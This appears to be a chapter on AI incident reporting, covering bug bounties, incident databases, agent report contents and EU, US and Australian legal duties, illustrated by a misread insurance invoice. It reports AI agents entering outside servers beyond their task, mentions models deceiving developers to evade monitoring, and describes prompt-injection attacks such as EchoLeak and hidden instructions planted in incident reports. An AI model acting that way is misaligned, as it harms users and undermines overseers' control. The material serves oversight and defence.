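An insurer's engineer can report only the errors she has noticed, but a customer may notice one that she missed. For example, a customer with a burst pipe may have an invoice for €1,840 and a letter refusing her claim on the grounds that her loss was €1.84.

### What outsiders can see

The pipeline records claim 4417 as a success, but the customer can see immediately that it isn't. The plumber is affected too, although he has no contract with the insurer and appears in its log only as a name on an invoice. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes a version of this problem in which agent A passes harmful instructions to agent B, and the company running A doesn't observe what B then does.

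Outsiders can also compare products. A builder whose customers use four different insurers may hear that three of those insurers refused claims in the same odd way, which would suggest that the three use the same software. Each insurer sees only its own claims. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that the signs of an incident can be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and application developers, none of whom sees everything. They add that when harm is spread thinly over many people, detecting it may depend entirely on reports from those people.

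The customer can't see the insurer's log, though, so her report helps only if it reaches somebody who can.

### One report from discovery to fix

In 2025 researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to its users' mail and documents. An email with hidden instructions could make it leak confidential data without the user doing anything. The researchers reported the flaw, which became known as EchoLeak, and Microsoft fixed it.

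The report was useful to Microsoft, but other companies learned less from it. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), the public advisories describe what happened but omit the details that would show why the assistant followed the instructions in the email. A company with a similar assistant can't tell from the advisories whether its own filters would have stopped the attack.

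Many reports stall earlier. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting schemes and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Their findings and the EchoLeak case suggest where a report can get stuck:

| Step | What can stop the report |
|---|---|
| Find a channel | Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had one |
| Fit the scope | Google distinguishes four categories of attack through prompts, and its security programme accepts three |
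| Describe the flaw | Most forms ask only for the model's name, but developers also need the version, the product and the user's location |
| Reach everyone affected | There is little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors |
| Share the lesson | The public notice may omit the cause, as with EchoLeak |

### The FLARE-AI audit and form

The 12 schemes belong to AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. One of them, the OECD's, is a proposed format that had no public form at the time. The shortest form has 7 fields and the longest 53. Other features vary as much:

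| Feature | Schemes out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Accepts anonymous reports | 3 |
| Offers a route to public disclosure | 9 |
| Shares reports or coordinates with other organisations | 8 |
| Gives guidance on child sexual abuse material | 1 |

The last row matters because possessing such material can be a crime, even for someone who only wants to report that a model produced it.

Longpre and colleagues group the gaps under five headings: channels that are hard to find, unclear scope, missing technical details, poor coordination, and too little guidance on illegal material. They propose a single form, also called FLARE-AI, which opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.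 The other two answers determine which further questions appear.

A FLARE-AI report has up to 30 fields, of which only six are compulsory. The reporter gets a file that other programs can read, and can download it or send it to any of several dozen developers, security bodies and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports itself, partly because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

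Security researchers tested early versions of the form by using them to report real flaws they had found. They had trouble with ambiguous terms, missing "unknown" options and file uploads with no room for an explanation, and the team changed the form to fix these problems. The sessions show that experts can complete the form. Whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs is still untested, and Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future work.

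The customer with the burst pipe could answer the opening questions, but the form suggests recipients based on the AI system involved, and her letter doesn't name one. She would have to choose "unknown", which leaves little basis for suggesting recipients. She would do better to phone the insurer.

### What bug-bounty programmes cover

A *bug bounty* is a reward that a company pays to outsiders who find flaws in its products. Some companies also run disclosure programmes that accept reports without promising money. Longpre and colleagues describe the following programmes:

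| Company | What it accepts | What it excludes or redirects |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Security and privacy attacks, including hidden instructions and theft of model weights | Content violations, which have a separate channel |
| OpenAI | Security flaws in ChatGPT and its programming interfaces | Objectionable content, which has its own form |
| Anthropic | Security flaws, through an open disclosure form | Uninvited researchers, in the case of its separate bounty for model safety |

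Programmes often exclude bias, misinformation and misuse. They would probably exclude claim 4417 too, because it involved no attack. A researcher who found that a model misreads amounts written in continental format might only be sent a link to a feedback page, even though the finding could save many companies money.

Researchers also need legal protection, because testing a system for flaws can look like breaking into it. A *safe harbour* is a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow the programme's rules. Those rules typically set out which systems they may test and how. American copyright law has limited exemptions for security research.

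A company can promise not to take legal action against researchers who report flaws, but it can't make that promise on behalf of others. Somebody who finds the same flaw in four companies' products therefore needs four promises, and none of them would protect a person from prosecution for keeping illegal images as evidence. Ordinary companies that use AI may have no programme for outside researchers. If a researcher sent an insurer a fake plumber's invoice to test how its AI pipeline read it, the insurer might well treat it as attempted fraud. The insurer could avoid this by offering a test account that never pays out.

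### Three public databases

Once an incident is public, it may enter a database that anyone can search. The AI Incident Database indexes harms and near harms from AI systems in use, so that others can learn from them. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a similar collection by independent researchers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers news articles about AI incidents.

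| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public submissions, mostly of news reports, which editors review | Public submissions, which editors review | News articles |
| Entry criteria | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | A public event that causes or could cause harm; also controversies | Actual harm, or a hazard that could plausibly lead to it |
| Some of its fields | Developer, deployer, harmed parties | Developer, deployer, country, sector, purpose | Headline, date, country |
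| Size | Incident numbers up to 1,618 by the end of July 2026 | 905 entries in May 2024 | About 19,565 incidents and hazards |

The monitor's total on the OECD's website is about 12 times the highest number in the AI Incident Database. The monitor also counts hazards, and its entries include a Dutch company's lawsuit over the use of its product data to train ChatGPT, so the ratio doesn't measure how many incidents the database misses.

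The collections are difficult to combine because they record different information. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and found only six fields in common, such as the date and the developer. One had no field for the sector, and the other had none for the people harmed. Counting the banking incidents that harmed pensioners, for example, requires both fields.

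None of the three contains the logs and system details needed to establish a cause, according to Ezell and colleagues. A reader may learn that a chatbot insulted somebody, but not which instruction or part of its training caused it.

### Why the counts are not incident rates

Booth (2026) wrote in *TIME*, based on the AI Incident Database, that reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Use of AI systems also grew quickly in those years, so the increase alone does not show that AI became more dangerous. Showing that would require a rate, such as the number of incidents per decision made by AI systems.

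The choice of denominator can reverse the trend. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention, but their share of all AI news has fallen. Neither figure measures the risk per use.

The numerator is unreliable too, because it depends on what editors and volunteers have had time to collect. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 108 new incident numbers for November 2025 to January 2026. A later roundup by Atherton (2026) lists 148 for May to July, which leaves 109 for February to April. The 36% increase between the last two periods may not mean that incidents became more frequent, because the newest batch includes older events, a cluster of reports from Kosovo and a number of incidents with self-driving vehicles, some of which came from systematic searches. Our World in Data (2025), in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents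 and controversies*, warns that the database also keeps revising its counts for past years.

A few contributors and newspapers have a large influence on what these databases contain. By Agarwal and Nene's figures, four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of May 2024. *The Guardian* was the most frequent source. In AIAAIC, 47% of the entries concerned the United States, which may reflect where AI is used, where journalists write about it in English, or both.

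Failures inside pipelines are particularly unlikely to reach public incident databases. In the case of the €1.84 burst-pipe claim, the customer would have to notice the error, suspect that software caused it and interest a journalist. Her letter probably doesn't mention a language model. Most people in her position would complain to the insurer, get their money and tell nobody else. Tesla, Facebook and Google, whose products the public sees every day, were among the companies whose systems appeared most often in the AI Incident Database in 2024.

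If a newspaper did discover the wrongly refused claims, the database might add a single entry for all of them. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an unsolved problem whether to count a recurring failure as one incident or many. The databases are good for finding examples of what can go wrong.

### What a report on an agent must contain

A newspaper article seldom contains enough to repair an agent. Ezell and colleagues therefore distinguish between what a company should put in an incident report and what it should keep for investigators who ask:

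| Subject | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| System | Exact model and version, settings, links to public documentation | Training methods, history of changes, access to the system for a rerun |
| Context and actions | Extracts from the log without personal details | All inputs and outputs, with times |
| Reasoning | Relevant extracts that are not sensitive | The full written reasoning |
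| Tools | Name, version, what each tool can do and who may use it | Every call and response, and the tool's state before and after |

A model's written reasoning can reveal a false assumption, but it needs careful reading because it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) extends the list for agents that an attacker has compromised. It names 17 elements, drawing on 23 experts. Several come in pairs, one for what the design allowed and one for what happened: the tools available and the tools used, the autonomy permitted and the autonomy exercised, the agents in the plan and the agents that took part. A report that lists only an agent's permission to send payments, for example, doesn't show whether the agent sent any.

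They also ask for everything the agent read from and wrote to its memory, because an attacker can plant an instruction there long before it takes effect. The report should state whose identity the agent acted under and trace the chain of delegation back to the person or agent that gave the original order. If several agents took part, it should also include the messages they sent one another.

The list also includes the tokens an agent used to log in to other systems. A report should identify these tokens without reproducing them, because a reader could use a working token to log in.

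### A short report on claim 4417

Suppose the customer telephones and quotes the claim number from her letter. An engineer uses it to find the trace, and the insurer then writes this report:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The pipeline refused a valid claim for water damage |
| Harm | The customer did not receive the €1,590 due after her excess of €250; about 1,200 other claims need checking |
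| Timing | The fault was live for 30 nights; a customer's call revealed it |
| System | Extraction model and version; instruction version; temperature setting |
| Context | The invoice read "1.840,00"; the instructions said to treat every point as a decimal mark |
| Reasoning | Extraction stored none; the draft decision compared €1.84 with the excess |
| Tools | Policy lookup returned the right policy; posting wrote the refusal to the ledger |
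| Permissions | Draft decision could refuse claims without a clerk's approval, and did so |
| Identity and delegation | A scheduled job started the run under the insurer's service account |
| Other models involved | Draft decision received the extracted amount but not the scanned invoice |
| Evidence kept | Full trace and invoice, available to an investigator on request |
| Action taken | The insurer corrected the instruction, paid the claim and began checking the others |

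Without the context row, a reader would assume that the model can't read invoices, and the model's developer might spend weeks looking for a fault that was in the insurer's own instructions. The permissions row suggests a second repair, which is to have a clerk approve any refusal based on an implausibly small amount.

### Detail, privacy and trade secrets

The report above contains no name or policy number, but the trace behind it contains both, and may also contain instructions that the insurer regards as a trade secret. Companies are unsure what they may legally store and share, and Ezell and colleagues expect this to discourage full reports. Deleting the data early protects customers but destroys evidence. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default.

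Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that an attacker might break into a system subject to mandatory reporting just to force its owner to reveal confidential information in the report. They suggest releasing different versions of the report to different readers. For claim 4417, the public might learn that an insurer's software misread number formats, the model's developer would get the table, and an investigator or a court could examine the trace.

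For the public version, they prefer fixed categories to free text, which can identify a company or a person. Each category has to be broad enough to contain several reports. But if the only category is "wrong data", another insurer won't learn to check its continental invoices.

Even when a database publishes only totals, a competitor can sometimes learn about individual reports. For example, if the database publishes a category once it contains five reports, a competitor could file four invented ones and wait. If the category then appears with a total of five, the competitor knows that someone else has reported such an incident. Adding a small random number to each total makes this harder but also hides rare kinds of failure, which may be the most important to know about.

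Aviation incident reporting systems remove identities from reports after an analyst has asked the necessary questions. Ezell and colleagues found no comparable secure system for sharing detailed AI incident data between organisations.

### Reports filed by agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes that agents report incidents involving other agents. As agents interact with one another more often, they will witness events that no person sees. Such reports are most useful when an agent runs on a private computer, because no provider monitors it and only the other party to a transaction can notice a problem.

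An agent that handles the plumber's accounts might learn of the refusal, compare the €1.84 with his own copy of the invoice and send the insurer both figures. The report would be valuable because the agent has an independent source and the insurer can check the claim in seconds.

Most reports would be harder to check. Suppose agents take part in a million transactions a day, of which 100 involve a real incident. They report 80% of these and wrongly report 0.1% of the others. The receiver gets

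100 × 0.80 = 80 true reports and 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

Only about 7% of the reports are right. If an attacker adds 10,000 convincing fake reports, the share falls to 0.7%. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that somebody could flood a regulator with reports in this way to distract it from a real incident.

*Identity binding*, a partial remedy, ties an agent to a person or company responsible for it. A receiver can then limit reports from each source and ignore sources that have lied before. But an honest company's agent can still make mistakes, and an attacker may hijack an agent with a good reputation. The agents that most need watching may also be anonymous, leaving the reporter little to identify them by.

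If the receiver uses a language model to sort reports, an attacker can target the model through a report. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers could extract confidential information by exploiting agents that file or analyse reports. A report might contain a hidden instruction to send the sorting agent's other files to an outside address, much as the email did in EchoLeak.

The proposal has not been tested yet, and the experiments on failed tools give reason for caution, since models sometimes state values that no tool returned. It seems reasonable to treat an agent's report as an alert that a person or an ordinary program must confirm. The receiver could ask for evidence it can check, such as a transaction number and the two conflicting amounts, and review reports without it last. An agent's report alone should not be enough to shut down another company's system, because a competitor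 could then do so with a single false report.

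## Legal duties to keep logs and report incidents

Staff, customers and researchers can choose whether to report an error. The company that runs the system usually holds the best evidence, and a law can require it to keep that evidence and tell an authority what went wrong.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires both logging and incident reporting. Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a system in its work. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, according to the definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. An insurer that builds its own claims pipeline is therefore both provider and deployer.

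The strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts. The others are used for purposes listed in an annex to the act, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification.

### Automatic logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when the system may present a risk, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, where they must include the start and end of each use and the database searched. For other systems, the provider must decide what to record. If Article 12 covered the system that processed claim 4417, an entry reading "success, amount 1.84" might not be enough, but the article doesn't explicitly require the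 log to include the scanned text as well.

Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both articles cover only logs under the company's control, so they cover batch results held by a model provider only if the company copies them before they expire.

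A six-month retention period for logs covers the longest detection delay in Wu's study, which was 60 days, but is too short for a fault first found in a yearly audit.

### Serious incidents of high-risk systems

Article 73 obliges the provider of a high-risk system to report a *serious incident* to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the country where it occurred. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

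- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73*, the amended text on the Commission's website, sets three deadlines, all counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

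| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a *widespread infringement* that harms people's collective interests in several countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are maximums. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

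The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts configuration changes and edits to log files as possible alterations. If the insurer's pipeline were high-risk, an engineer who overwrote the instruction about decimal points could destroy evidence. She could instead stop the posting stage, copy the instruction and the traces, inform the authority and then correct the instruction.

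Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

The draft also narrows the category of fundamental rights. Providers would report only breaches that interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, such as a credit scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region. The law firm Latham & Watkins nevertheless reads the draft's examples as a sign that the Commission wants a broad reporting duty. The examples of indirect causes support that reading. One is a loan refused because a system wrongly rated a person as unreliable, though a single refused loan would still fail the large-scale test.

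### General-purpose models

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, broadly the most capable ones, to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Many pipelines depend on these models.

The article sets no reporting deadline in days, and the act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for models. The draft guidance therefore refers providers to the EU's Code of Practice, which they can voluntarily follow to demonstrate compliance. The code sets deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

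### Which duties bind now

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Combined with the general dates in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended articles, this gives the following timetable:

| Duty | Applies from |
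|---|---|
| Article 55: incidents involving general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
| Article 73: serious incidents of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 12, 19 and 26: logs, and notices from deployers, for the uses listed in the annex | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

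Article 73 has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but it probably binds almost nobody yet. The EU has postponed some of the act's rules, including those that classify a system as high-risk. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly after that date. This exemption covers every hiring system on sale today. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the amended monitoring requirement as in force with a grace period. A court could read these clauses differently, so a cautious provider would still report a death.

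If a company sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling units of the same design afterwards without meeting the new rules, so the exemption can last for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

The postponement also means that two duties that depend on each other can start at different times. Even where Article 73 already binds a provider, the deployer's legal duty to tell that provider about an incident does not start until December 2027 or later.

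The act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft in September 2025. Its consultation page, which offers both the guidance and the reporting form as drafts, invited comments until 7 November. The draft guidance is unfinished in places, for example in the list of situations in which a deployer counts as unable to reach the provider. Even a final version would only explain how the Commission interprets the law, and courts could disagree.

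### Six reporting rules compared

California's SB 53 regulates the developers of the most advanced AI models, whatever the models are used for, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. A federal AI Incident Reporting Act has only been proposed. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices. Its incident-reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, more than a year before its main product requirements, according to the legal news service Mondaq.

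Australia's rules are not yet law. In November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all the recommendations of the review that followed the Medicare intrusion, including mandatory reporting by AI companies. According to The Standard, he also promised a regulator that can impose significant penalties and intends to introduce a bill in 2027.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Near misses | Penalty |
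|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national authority or, in some cases, the AI Office | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | No | Member states set it; the AI Office can impose fines in its own cases |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay | Not mentioned | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
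| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, through a single EU platform | Flaw that attackers are exploiting, or severe incident affecting a product's security | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72, final report later | Voluntary | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, to California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only certain deception by a model | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
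| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, to an office in New York's financial regulator | Safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Much as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |
| Australia's plan (not yet law) | AI companies; recipient not yet set | Misaligned behaviour or cyber incident | Not yet set | Not yet set | "Significant", amount not yet set |

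Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the final report on a severe incident is due a month after the 72-hour notice. Staged reporting suits pipelines better than a single deadline, because a company often knows that something is wrong long before it knows the cause.

Australia's trigger, misbehavior by an AI system, is potentially the widest because a system can misbehave without harming anyone. At present, companies decide for themselves whether to notify anyone of a breach by their agents, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October. Both said they would welcome a legal duty.

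### A pipeline wrongly refuses 490 people

If the insurer's pipeline refused 490 valid claims in one night and the letters went out, the AI Act probably wouldn't require a report. The Act's annex of high-risk uses covers insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover. Deciding whether to pay for a burst pipe is not on the list, so the duties to keep logs and report serious incidents don't apply. If a public authority used a similar pipeline to decide who receives welfare benefits, the system would be high-risk.

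Even then, 490 wrong refusals would not automatically be a serious incident. The draft guidance lists misclassification as an example of an incident or malfunction, so the first part of the definition is met. The harm is harder to establish:

- **Health.** Nobody is injured, although losing a benefit could make somebody ill.
- **Property.** The draft looks for damage that makes property unusable, and for a loss above 5% of its purchase price. A refused payment does no such damage by itself.
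- **Fundamental rights.** If the errors fall on people at random, this category probably doesn't apply. If they fall mostly on people with foreign documents, because the system misreads continental amounts, they begin to resemble the draft's example of the credit scoring system.

Who the 490 people are therefore matters more than how many there are. To find out who they are, the authority would need to compare the wrong refusals with the correct ones, which is another reason to keep logs of successful runs.

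Other European laws may apply to the insurer. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial companies to report major incidents involving their information technology. It was written for disruptions and security failures, so it applies more clearly to a ledger that crashes than to one that works normally but contains wrong refusals. The EU's data protection law requires notice of certain breaches of personal data, which would include a medical report sent to a stranger but not usually a misread amount.

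Neither American law applies, because the insurer doesn't develop frontier models. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply either, because the insurer doesn't sell software and there was no attack. Australia's plan is aimed at AI companies, and it is unclear whether "misaligned behaviour" would include a misread decimal point. The insurer could therefore send wrong letters to all 490 customers without having to report it to any AI regulator.

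### An agent enters an outside system without causing harm

Suppose an AI laboratory is running an agent internally, and the agent gets into another organisation's server, reads some harmless files and leaves.

| Rule | Must somebody report it? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No. The agent serves no high-risk purpose, and none of the four harms occurred |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Possibly, if the model is on the EU market |
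| Cyber Resilience Act | Not the laboratory. The maker of the server's software might have to, if the agent exploited a flaw in it |
| SB 53 | Usually not, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury |
| RAISE Act | Probably the same answer as SB 53, from January 2027 |
| Australia's plan | Probably, if the final law follows the announcement |

Article 55 is the most difficult case. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions. A laboratory could argue that its agent was running an internal test and was never meant to reach a real server. That argument is weaker if the agent used a model already on the market. The Code of Practice includes cyberattacks among the breaches that must be reported within five days, but a provider could still dispute whether an intrusion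 that caused no damage is serious.

The Cyber Resilience Act refers to flaws that a *malicious actor* has exploited. If an agent breaks in while researching medical spending, neither the agent nor the company running it is obviously malicious. The software's maker should still report the flaw, because a criminal could use it next.

One category of reportable incident in SB 53 doesn't require any harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the agent had disguised its requests to escape a monitor, the laboratory might have had to report the disguise even though it didn't have to report the intrusion.

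### When several systems cause the harm together

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that each incident involves one system, one event and one cause. It cites Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any agreement between sellers. Each algorithm may have worked as intended. In the 2010 "Flash Crash", automated trading systems reacted to one another and cut the value of shares by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes.

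Harm can also build up from steps that look innocent separately. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite an attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers split their work into small tasks and had Claude carry them out without telling it the purpose. They argue that harm that builds up this way would not clearly be reportable under the draft, and they want the guidance to recognise harm from interactions and from repeated small events.

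The EU AI Act's reporting duty covers incidents that an AI system causes indirectly, and the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse expressly includes interaction with other AI systems. The draft guidance treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. Malfunctions in two systems can both meet that test for the same harm, in which case both providers would have to report. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission could then link the two reports.

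The test fails when either of two errors would have been enough to cause the harm, as in the storm claim with both a misread date and the wrong terms. If two companies supplied those stages, each could truthfully argue that the customer would have lost her money even without its error. Under a strict reading of the test, neither error counts as a cause, so neither provider has to report. The guidance could fix this by adding that a malfunction also counts as a cause if it would have caused the harm by itself.

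Fernández Ashman and colleagues also criticise the lack of a structured route for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents. The act lets people file complaints about suspected violations, and the AI Office can start using its powers after receiving one. But a researcher who notices that two lawful pricing programs are driving up each other's prices has no violation to complain about.

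### Thresholds that wait for harm

The draft guidance describes Article 73 as an early warning system but confirms that the act contains no duty to report ordinary incidents. A sudden drop in accuracy or an unexpected action becomes reportable only once it has led to one of the four harms. If a hospital's diagnostic system misses a tumour and a doctor notices in time, the authority may never hear of the error, and doctors at another hospital using the same system may not catch it.

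The Commission justifies the threshold on the grounds that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. That is a real risk, since very few of the privacy reports at Services Australia turned out to be serious. A regulator for the whole of Europe would have a much longer queue, and the report about the tumour could wait for months.

Separating reports of serious harm from reports of near misses would avoid most of these problems. The law could still set a deadline for reporting serious harm, while near misses would go to a confidential service that sorts them and sends out warnings, as NASA does for aviation. The Cyber Resilience Act does part of this by letting companies report near misses voluntarily.

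### A clock that starts with awareness

Every deadline in force starts only after the company learns of the problem, so it cannot shorten the time before discovery. In the Medicare case, the notice came 83 days after the intrusion, and OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for about the first 54. A 15-day limit from the day it found out would have moved the notice to day 69, and a 24-hour limit would have moved it to day 55.

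Counting a reporting deadline from the event would be unfair, because a company can't report what it has no means of knowing. A compromise is to count from when the company knew *or should have known* about the event. The FAA uses that wording for pilots who want to avoid a penalty. For an AI company, a regulator could ask whether the evidence was in the logs and whether a reasonable check would have found it, which would reward companies that read their traces.

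Penalties can have the opposite effect. Suppose a company suspects a fault that would cost €1 million to report and repair. If the company finds the fault and hides it, there is a 5% chance that the authority discovers this and adds a fine of €15 million. If the company never looks, there is the same chance that it has to pay for the repair, but it has concealed nothing. (All the figures are invented.)

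| Choice | Expected cost with only a duty to report | Expected cost if failing to monitor is also punishable |
|---|---|---|
| Look and report | €1 million | €1 million |
| Look and hide | 0.05 × €16 million = €0.8 million | €0.8 million |
| Don't look | 0.05 × €1 million = €0.05 million | €0.05 million + 0.10 × €15 million = €1.55 million |

If the law only requires companies to report incidents, a company's cheapest option by far is not to monitor its system. The last column adds a 10% chance that an inspector discovers this and fines the company another €15 million. Monitoring then becomes worthwhile, which is a strong argument for the EU's duties to keep logs and monitor, and against postponing the duty to keep logs.

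Hiding the fault is still slightly cheaper than reporting it, but reporting becomes cheaper when the chance of discovery exceeds 1 in 16, or about 6%. Protected whistleblowers and outside researchers raise that chance, so effective voluntary channels strengthen the legal duty. A regulator can also make reporting cheaper. Under the AI Act, authorities setting a fine consider whether the company reported the violation itself, but the act does not promise to waive the fine, whereas the FAA does for honest mistakes.

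### A proposal for national security

Most of these rules wait for harm. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a different trigger for the most advanced models in the United States. His model is the treatment of incidents in nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, where a single failure could also kill thousands of people. It would work as follows:

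1. **Make the case.** Before releasing a model, the provider writes a *national security case*, a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Each claim needs evidence. One claim might be that the model can't help a person without security training to find and exploit a flaw in realistic conditions.
2. **Watch for contrary evidence.** Any event that weakens a claim in the case is an incident, whether or not it causes harm.
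3. **Notify.** The provider informs a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident.
4. **Contain.** The agency coordinates emergency measures if necessary.
5. **Investigate and repair.** The agency can examine the model and its documentation, and can require all relevant providers to improve their safeguards.

The second step makes near misses reportable without requiring a list of every possible accident. For example, if a provider had claimed that its agent could not break into outside systems, the harmless intrusion above would contradict that claim, and the provider would have a day to report it. The fifth step would make a lesson from one laboratory binding on the others, which addresses a weakness of reporting within one company.

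The trigger for reporting depends on a document the provider writes. A provider that makes few or vague claims will have few incidents to report, so the agency would have to review each document and reject those that claim too little. The 24-hour limit also starts only when the provider discovers an incident, so the proposal doesn't solve the problem of incidents the provider doesn't notice. Ortega acknowledges that users and companies building on the models may also need a way to report incidents.

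The proposal's scope is a more serious limitation after the events of 2026. It covers models that a company has released to the public, but the agents that entered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face were running internally at OpenAI. Ortega notes that a company could in principle also write such a case for internal use. Extending the duty to internal use would have covered both intrusions.

### What regulators have received so far

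There is little public evidence on whether these duties produce useful reports. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission of serious incidents but does not require anyone to publish them. Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires California's emergency office to produce anonymised summaries of the incidents reported to it. Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act began only in September 2026.

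The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries were for the risks of advanced AI as of the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used public information, so it may have missed confidential channels, and it did not count how many reports were made.

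Privacy law has a longer record of reporting duties, and Services Australia's late notices suggest that a legal duty alone does not produce prompt reports.
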